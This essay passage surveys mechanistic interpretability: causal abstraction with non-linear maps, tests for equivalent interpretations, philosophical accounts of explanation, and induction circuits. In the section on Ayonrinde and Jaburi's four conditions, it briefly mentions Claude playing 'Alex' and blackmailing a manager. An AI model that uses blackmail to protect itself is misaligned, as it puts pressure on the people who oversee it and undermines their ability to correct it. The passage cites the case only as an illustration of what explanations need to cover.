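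To do an interchange intervention in this case, the researcher transforms the activations with a reversible map, swaps some of the resulting numbers, transforms everything back and lets the network continue. A computer searches for the map that gives the highest accuracy. The map was originally a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect matching in every network that meets five conditions:

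- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

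Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding errors, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition. Language models can in theory fail the third, but they seem to meet it in practice.

The exclusive-or network shows why the theorem is true. With only the neurons for "either" and "both", (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, so no map can distinguish them. A third neuron could be 0.01 if the first input is true and 0 otherwise, a value too small to affect anything later in the network. The network would still compute "either but not both", but all four inputs would have different activations. A complicated map could then recover the inputs from the activations and put "first only" in one slot, "second only" in another, and a code for the original input in a third.

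Suppose we copy "first only" from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0). The three slots now hold a combination that no input produces, so the map can turn it back into any activations, including ones that make the network answer 0, as the "first only, or second only" algorithm requires. The same method works for every other swap. The network therefore gets a perfect score for an algorithm it doesn't use, because the map does the calculation.

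### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks on the two-name task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time or in reverse. The map was a reversible neural network.

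With this map, models with random weights reached 100% accuracy, whatever their size, on sentences that the researchers had not used to train the map. Only the two largest models learn the task when fully trained, so the map had presumably learned it instead, much as a powerful probe can learn labels that the network does not represent. On the task of comparing pairs, a small network with random weights scored over 80%.

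Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One candidate for the pairs task copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. Even with the flexible map, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, since the information seemed to be in the activations. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a computer can find it from a limited number of examples.

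### Restricting the matching

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't act as a lookup table that assigns each input a convenient answer, so a good score is stronger evidence for the proposed explanation. Some evidence also suggests that networks store variables linearly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that concepts in deep networks behave roughly like directions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stored non-linearly, although small networks that process a sequence step by step sometimes store variables that way.

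In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, a linear map's score rose during training at about the time the model learned the task, whereas a large non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start. The linear map may therefore be the better instrument, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't support this intuition with a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

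If we allow only rotations, we will miss a variable that the network stores along a curve, like the position of the car in Goodfire's example. But allowing too many kinds of map will lead us to accept strange claims. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One part checks whether the objects in the first pair are the same, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair. But if the objects in the first pair are the same and the answer is "yes", those in the second pair must be the same too, so a permissive enough map can construct the missing variable from the other two. Whether the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs therefore depends on which maps we allow.

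Restricting the maps to linear ones wouldn't have made Méloux and colleagues' explanations unique either. They matched variables directly with neurons and still found many matchings.

### New inputs and simpler accounts

Another safeguard is to test the matching on inputs that differ from those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of those names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of names.

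The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would reveal memorising. The same maps had done very well on unseen sentences that reused familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test sentences would not have exposed the failure. Success on unfamiliar names would be good evidence against memorising, but more than one explanation would still fit, because "either but not both" has several matchings that work for every possible input.

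Researchers might also prefer the simplest explanation that passes the tests, which would rule out the redundant exclusive-or formulas. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this preference can do much more, and ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one extra neuron. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They would rather make the tests stricter, for example by requiring a causal reason for every component an explanation leaves out.

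Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a network that judges whether two objects are the same gets one particular pair wrong. An algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly less well, but it lets a researcher call the network's answer a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more and lead to better predictions.

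### Accepting explanations as equivalent

The remaining option is to stop asking for one explanation and work out which differences between explanations matter. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several working explanations is true.

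Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, "not both, and either" and "not (both or neither)" should count as one explanation, at least for a researcher who treats "both" and "not both" as labels for the same variable.

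They also devised a test of whether two models share an interpretation, which doesn't require anyone to write the interpretation down. The researcher makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. Then they check whether one variant of a model has activations more like another variant of the same model or more like the other model's. If the two models work in the same way, each should come out closer about half the time. The score is

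1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each model, and s is how often a model's own variant was closer. If this happens in half of the comparisons, s equals n and the score is 1. If it always happens, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one scored 0.01. This is good evidence that the test can detect when models that all give the right answers use different methods.

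The evidence from language models is weaker. On the two-name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. But models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which could itself make their activations similar. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found, because they needed to know which components were outside the circuit to make the variants. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. In GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech scored 0.48 against predicting the next word in ordinary text, about the same as two different ways of sorting scored against each other.

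If the test proves reliable, it could supply part of the similarity condition that the wind-tunnel analogy requires. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large, because the two models scored as equivalent on this task.

They also prove two bounds, which assume, among other things, that a small change in a circuit can't cause an unlimited change in its activations. If two models' activations differ by more than their outputs and the approximation errors can explain, their interpretations must differ too. Similar activations limit how far apart the interpretations can be, but this limit is weak for a very abstract interpretation because models can implement it in so many ways.

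### What the available experiments can separate

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that a researcher can't tell apart with the observations and interventions available. If the researcher can only see outputs, the two exclusive-or algorithms are in the same class. Interchange interventions separate the two algorithms, but they don't separate "both" from "not both". The paper compares this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so that telling them apart takes a magnet.

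A researcher who follows the paper's advice would state the quantity to be measured, the interventions allowed and the hypotheses that would still fit the results. For example, if changing a layer makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, the researcher would limit the claim to the prompts tested, because the change may not work on a new kind of request.

The position paper draws on theorems about when a method can recover the variables behind its data. One theorem concerns a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. If the pairs vary the concepts in enough different ways, the method recovers each concept that changes, but not the concepts' order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, however large the model or the dataset. A researcher would need to find or write pairs in which the sentiment changes but the topic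 stays the same.

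## When such a study counts as an explanation

The Wright brothers could look up in a table of measured lift how much a given wing shape would produce at a given angle, and they designed a good glider from those figures. But the table doesn't explain why moving air can hold up a glider and its pilot.

### What the table can do

Each entry in the table describes what happened in the tunnel. If the same wing behaves the same way next week, the entry also supports a prediction. Prediction doesn't require knowing causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine someone who predicts high ice-cream sales from reports of shark attacks. The prediction works because hot weather brings people to both the beach and the kiosk, but closing the kiosks would not protect swimmers. The lift table supports control as well as prediction,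 because the Wrights tilted the wings themselves and measured the result. A pilot who wants more lift can use the table to choose how far to tilt the wing.

An explanation answers a why-question, and Thompson adds in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that the question should specify the range of cases the answer has to cover. Suppose someone asks why this glider's lift rose when the pilot tilted the wings. The table supplies a fair answer: "Because this wing lifts more at steeper angles, up to a point." If the question is why wings lift at all, the answer has to include facts that aren't in the table: how a wing turns the air downwards, how the pressure above it becomes lower than the pressure below, and how friction near the surface determines the circulation in Kutta and Joukowski's formula.

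Statisticians use "explain" in another sense, in which a model explains the variation it predicts. Thompson's example is a project called "Explaining the Human Visual Brain", which ranked models by how well they predicted brain activity. The 2023 study that counted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as explained used the word in this sense too.

### An induction head, step by step

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation needs beyond a good table. An induction head is a convenient case for comparing their views because the circuit is small. Suppose a text mentions "Zorvan Peel", a made-up name that the model can't have memorised, and the word "Zorvan" appears again later. As Millière and Buckner describe the circuit, two attention heads in different layers produce the continuation "Peel":

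1. At the position of "Peel", a head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding word and writes a record into the residual stream: the word before this one is "Zorvan".
2. At the second "Zorvan", the induction head, in a later layer, searches the earlier positions for a record that matches the current word.
3. It finds the match at "Peel", copies that word to the current position, and so raises the score of "Peel" as the next word.

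The record works like a variable in a computer program. The same part of the residual stream can hold "Zorvan", "Wilbur" or any other word, so the circuit works for names that never occurred in training.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that one can say what would have happened if things had been different. The induction circuit supports many claims of this kind. If the text had said "Zorvan Marsh", the model would have predicted "Marsh". If a researcher erased the record at "Peel" and wrote it at the word "engine" instead, the model should predict "engine", even though the text has not changed.

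On this view the lift table explains something, since it shows what the lift would have been at another angle. The circuit explains more because it also shows what would happen if something inside the system changed. This fits the ordinary judgement that the table explains more than a list of coincidences but less than a theory of flow.

### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known statement of a stricter view, that researchers explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. William Bechtel developed a similar view. The lift table fails this standard because it omits whatever connects the angle to the lift. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about a heated metal rod. "All metals expand when heated" is a law, but a mechanistic explanation would describe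 how the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly and so sit further apart.

The induction circuit does well by this standard. Its parts are two heads and a record, and their activities are writing, matching and copying. Their organisation matters too, because the record must exist before the induction head can read it. A transformer with only one attention layer can't implement this circuit because it has no later layer to read the record.

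Millière and Buckner use the mechanistic view against what they call the re-description fallacy, the familiar argument that language models "merely" predict the next word or multiply matrices. Both descriptions are true, but neither identifies the mechanism behind a particular ability.

Some philosophers of psychology think the parts matter less. They explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, as a manager might describe an assembly line by listing its tasks. "Record the preceding word, search the records, copy the match" is an explanation of this type, and it would also fit a network that did the same things without attention heads. Mechanists reply that such a list shows only how the system could work and remains a sketch until someone finds the parts. According to Thompson, an account that leaves out the physical details covers more systems but is less precise about any one of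 them.

### Which parts belong

A mechanist needs a way to tell which parts of a system belong to the mechanism. Under Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

The induction head passes in both directions. Removing it harms the model's ability to continue the pattern, and the head's attention shifts to "Peel" when "Zorvan" returns. The earlier head's activity at "Peel" is the same whether or not "Zorvan" appears again, because the head writes its record before the name recurs and a model of this type can't use later text. A researcher who compared texts that repeat a name with texts that don't would therefore see no change in this head and would wrongly leave it out of the explanation.

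It is better to compare texts that repeat different names, because the record then changes, for example from "Zorvan" to "Wilbur". Yavuz's nearly constant "capital city neurons" fail this kind of comparison. So Craver's test gives sensible results in both cases, but only if the researcher varies the right aspect of the behaviour. Passing the test is also weak evidence by itself, because a new text changes thousands of activations, including some that later layers never use.

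### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information.

| Level | Question | Answer for the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal, and why does it make sense? | Predict the next word, on the assumption that a sequence seen once may recur |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations achieve it? | Record the preceding word, search for a match, copy the word found there |
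| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications with particular weights, running on a chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers already know nearly everything about a network at the implementation level. In most sciences, by contrast, people observe a phenomenon first and look for the mathematics afterwards. In the Bayesian wind tunnels, Bayes' rule describes the transformers' task at the computational level, while the three proposed stages belong to the algorithmic level.

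### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains explanations that researchers can extract. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every case. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned.

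A researcher's explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation that computes exclusive-or with a different algorithm from the network's therefore isn't faithful, even if it always gives the right answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view by adapting the "no miracles" argument for believing in scientific theories. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle for it to work so well if the theory were far from the truth. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They then extend the argument to researchers' accounts of networks. If an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them,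 it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be badly wrong.

The argument gives some reason to believe a successful account, but it doesn't establish its proponents' further claim that only one account can succeed. Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible explanations of one small network passed the standard tests. At the level of individual multiplications, the network performs only one calculation, but researchers want a short description, and there may be several good ones. A successful theory can also refer to things that don't exist. Carnot treated heat as a fluid, yet he correctly worked out that the best possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works.

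### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations have to meet.

| Condition | What the explanation must do | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | concern the network, not the software around it | an account based only on a chatbot's written reasoning |
| Ontic | refer to things that really exist | a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
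| Causal-mechanistic | trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps | a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten |
| Falsifiable | make predictions that a test could contradict | the model did it because models do such things |

These four conditions are too permissive. An ordered list of every multiplication a network performs on one sentence would meet them all, because it concerns the network, refers to real activations, leaves no gaps and could turn out to be mistaken. Yet no reader would learn from it how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short and understandable, but those requirements aren't among the four.

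In other respects the conditions are too strict. Hardly any published circuit traces a behaviour without gaps, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that replacing the network's calculation with some mechanistic explanations noticeably changes its performance. It seems better to treat a gapless account as an ideal than as a requirement.

The model-level condition also leaves out much of what people want explained. A language model itself only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. When Claude played Alex and blackmailed a manager, software had to choose a word from these probabilities and feed it back to the model, and repeat this hundreds of times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an account of the model alone may explain little about a system with tools, or about several models working together. They describe the focus on models as a historical accident, which makes it a reasonable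 way to divide the work rather than a principle about explanation.

### Choosing between valid explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) deals with what to do when more than one explanation qualifies. In its opening example, two research groups proposed inconsistent mechanisms for how the same model performed a mathematical task, and both explanations appeared valid. The paper recommends comparing such rivals by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It gives most weight to simplicity, to success with data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed, and to being hard to vary.

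An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve it. To make this precise, they give each explanation E the score

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the data if E is true, and k(E) measures E's complexity. Suppose that "the model repeats whatever followed last time" has a log probability of −100 and a complexity of 40, for a score of −140. Adding "except in poems" raises the complexity to 48. If the exception improves the log probability only to −97, the score falls to −145, so the exception looks like an excuse. If it improves it to −80, the score rises to −128, and the original explanation was missing something.

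Another of the formulas is less convincing. Unification is supposed to reward an explanation that connects many observations, and the version for data already collected is

log [P(all the observations | E) / (P(first | E) × P(second | E) × …)]

If a perfect law predicts every observation with certainty, each of these probabilities is 1. The measure of how much the law connects the observations is then log 1, which is zero.

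Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their own judgement to rate four methods against their list. They rate circuit analysis poor at unification, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time, and they rate compact proofs highest. In this method, a program uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network will be right on at least a certain share of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, checking every three-word input takes 125 trillion runs. If the explanation shows that one of the three words has little effect, and the proof can limit that effect, the program may need to check only 2.5 billion pairs. A good explanation therefore shortens the proof without weakening its guarantee much. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for large models this way.

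Simplicity is the most disputed virtue. Thompson quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simple theories to a broken thermometer that always reads zero. The comparison is a little unfair to a score like the one above, which weighs complexity against the evidence and so discourages ad hoc excuses. But a preference for simplicity would still favor the wrong explanation if the network had learned a clumsy algorithm.

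### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, focus more on how researchers arrive at explanations. They think that once a network is complicated enough, researchers should study it as biologists study an organism, using several methods and checking the results against one another. They contrast this with tools that answer one narrow question, such as which parts of an image influenced a particular decision.

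One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would have shown that it influenced the answer, but not why it had more influence than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict.

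Biologists divide an ability into simpler ones (decomposition), assign each to a part (localisation) and try to build the system up again from what they have learned (recomposition). Olah's group did all three with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They sorted neurons in the first five layers into families and traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors. They also tested the detectors on artificial curves with different colours and fills, to check that they weren't just responding to particular curved objects. A member of the group then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed design, and its responses were very similar to those of the original.

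The rebuilt network is the most impressive part of this work, since Jonas and Kording's lesions would not have enabled anyone to rebuild a microprocessor. It shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses those steps comes from the connections that the researchers traced in the trained network, because similar responses alone wouldn't prove it.

An account of the steps should also establish what the activations represent. Millière and Buckner require three things of an activation that represents something: it must carry the information, the model must use that information, and the activation must be capable of being wrong. Ripples on a pond may carry information about wooden letters thrown into it, but the pond doesn't use that information. They describe a better case, Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists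 of moves without being given the rules. When researchers altered its activations so that an empty square registered as occupied, in effect giving it a false belief about the game, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

### Explanation by training history

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks most of her colleagues focus too much on the finished network. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says they study how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Someone might discover a neuron that makes a model write more French when its activation rises, without learning why training produced it. She compares this to evolutionary biology, where an organ may be a leftover with no current use.

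Philosophers have long distinguished why something has a certain structure from how that structure works. The Wrights' tunnel tests explain why the 1902 glider had long, narrow wings, and the airflow explains how those wings held it up, but neither explanation replaces the other. Similarly, a model's training history would explain why it has an induction head, while the three steps explain how the model completes "Zorvan Peel".

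Small networks that learned modular addition show what a network's training history can add to an explanation. Millière and Buckner recount that the networks' accuracy on new sums stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. Researchers who already knew the final algorithm looked for it in earlier snapshots and found a sequence of changes that left no sign in the finished network. The networks had first memorised the training answers, then gradually formed the general method alongside them, and accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

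Saphra also makes the stronger claim that a model's training history can correct mistakes about its mechanism. Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French merely because the neuron interacts strongly with everything else. If a structure is responsible for an ability, she expects the two to appear together in training. She reports a case in which a model began to improve at some difficult points of grammar immediately after an internal structure developed.

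This is useful evidence, but a third change could have caused both. Comparing many training runs helps, because a structure and an ability that vary together from run to run are less likely to be linked by accident. Preventing the structure from forming, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selective neurons, is better still. The main obstacle is that companies rarely release snapshots from training, and researchers can hardly ever examine more than one training run of a large model.

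### Explanation by general principles

A physicist might object that work on individual circuits is too local, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi sympathise. They compare listing every feature in a model to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact, and they expect interpretability to progress faster if it finds general laws.

Thompson describes a form of explanation that suits this aim. Nerve cells with very different chemistry can respond to an electric current in the same way. Mathematicians showed that the equations for all the cells in one such class reduce to a single simple model, which explains why the chemical differences don't affect the response. Engineers can use the Reynolds number to give a similar explanation for wings without tracing individual molecules.

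A comparable result for networks might explain why transformers of many sizes develop induction heads. It would be more valuable than another description of one head, and it would bring researchers closer to the similarity condition that the wind-tunnel analogy requires. But someone auditing a particular model would still need to know which heads produce that model's behavior, just as an engineer needs to know the shape of the wing as well as the laws of airflow.

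### When the full account is too long

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, whose argument Thompson discusses, argue that people can understand a network only through an account short enough to take in, such as a textbook. No one can think about billions of weights at once. If a faithful account of a language model has to be far longer than any textbook, interpretability may be unable to provide an explanation that people can understand.

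Kästner and Crook answer that an explanation doesn't have to mention every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, but we can describe its method in a sentence or two. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. This is encouraging, though curve detection may be unusually easy to summarize.

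Thompson distinguishes whether an explanation is true from whether anyone understands it. A correct explanation in a message from aliens would still be correct if no human could follow it, and people may learn to follow explanations that baffle them today. She quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Her distinction allows a very long account to count as an explanation, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to act on one.

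Length may not be the only difficulty, since a network might use concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if nobody could ever translate it into human terms. They conjecture that networks rely on few or no such concepts, but leave the arguments for and against to others. Othello-GPT is a small piece of evidence for the conjecture, because researchers at first missed a concept it used that was easy to understand once someone had thought of it. They looked for black and white pieces and concluded that the model did not store the board linearly. A later group used linear probes to test whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, and could read the board accurately.

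The most general reply is idealisation, which means deliberately describing a system as simpler than it is. Kutta and Joukowski, for example, treated air as frictionless. Their theory predicts the lift of a long wing well, but it implies that the wing has no drag, which is badly wrong. Engineers therefore needed Prandtl's boundary-layer theory to know where they could safely ignore friction.

The three-step account of the induction circuit is also an idealisation. It assumes that the head looks for an exact match, whereas real induction heads can also attend to similar words. A researcher can measure the effect of this assumption by replacing the real head with an exact-match version. If the share of repeated names the model continues correctly falls from 90% to 85%, the simple account leaves out something that contributes five percentage points of accuracy on those texts.

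Whether that is good enough depends on what the account is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". An error of five points may not matter for steering a model roughly, but it could matter a great deal for ruling out dangerous behaviour, because the danger might lie in what the account leaves out. Idealisation also affects how to read the ontic condition. The wing and the air around it exist, even though frictionless air doesn't. It seems reasonable to require that the parts in an explanation be real and to let researchers simplify what those parts do.

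### From a reliable effect to a mechanism

Each claim in the list below is stronger than the one before it and needs more evidence. Asking which of them a study supports is often more useful than asking whether the study counts as an explanation.

1. The part has a reliable effect. Ablating the induction head makes the model worse at continuing repeated names. The researcher needs new prompts, a stated replacement value and measure of behaviour, and comparisons with other components, including some that matter for other tasks. Yavuz's "capital city neurons" had an effect of this kind but didn't get past it.

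2. The behaviour depends on the part in a known way. Specific changes move the answer in the direction that the researcher predicted, over a range of strengths and with activations that could occur in normal use. The lift table shows a dependence of this kind between angle and lift, as do Durand's propeller tests, and Vincenti's engineers could design well without going further.

3. The part has an identified role. Recordings from ordinary runs show that it carries certain information, interventions show that later layers use it, and a false value produces the matching mistake. The researcher also has to rule out a dormant path and test any suspected backups.

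4. A possible mechanism connects the parts. The researcher can write the steps as a program that reproduces the behaviour. Other programs may do so equally well.

5. The network uses this mechanism. The program's intermediate values match the network's on inputs that played no part in finding the match, a change at one step has the predicted effect on the next, and the rival programs that people have proposed fail some of these tests.

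6. The mechanism has a stated scope. The researcher specifies the inputs, the models and the precision for which the account holds, tests it near those limits, and reports how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained. For the induction circuit, this would include how similar two words must be to count as a match, and which larger models still rely on the circuit when they learn a task from a prompt.
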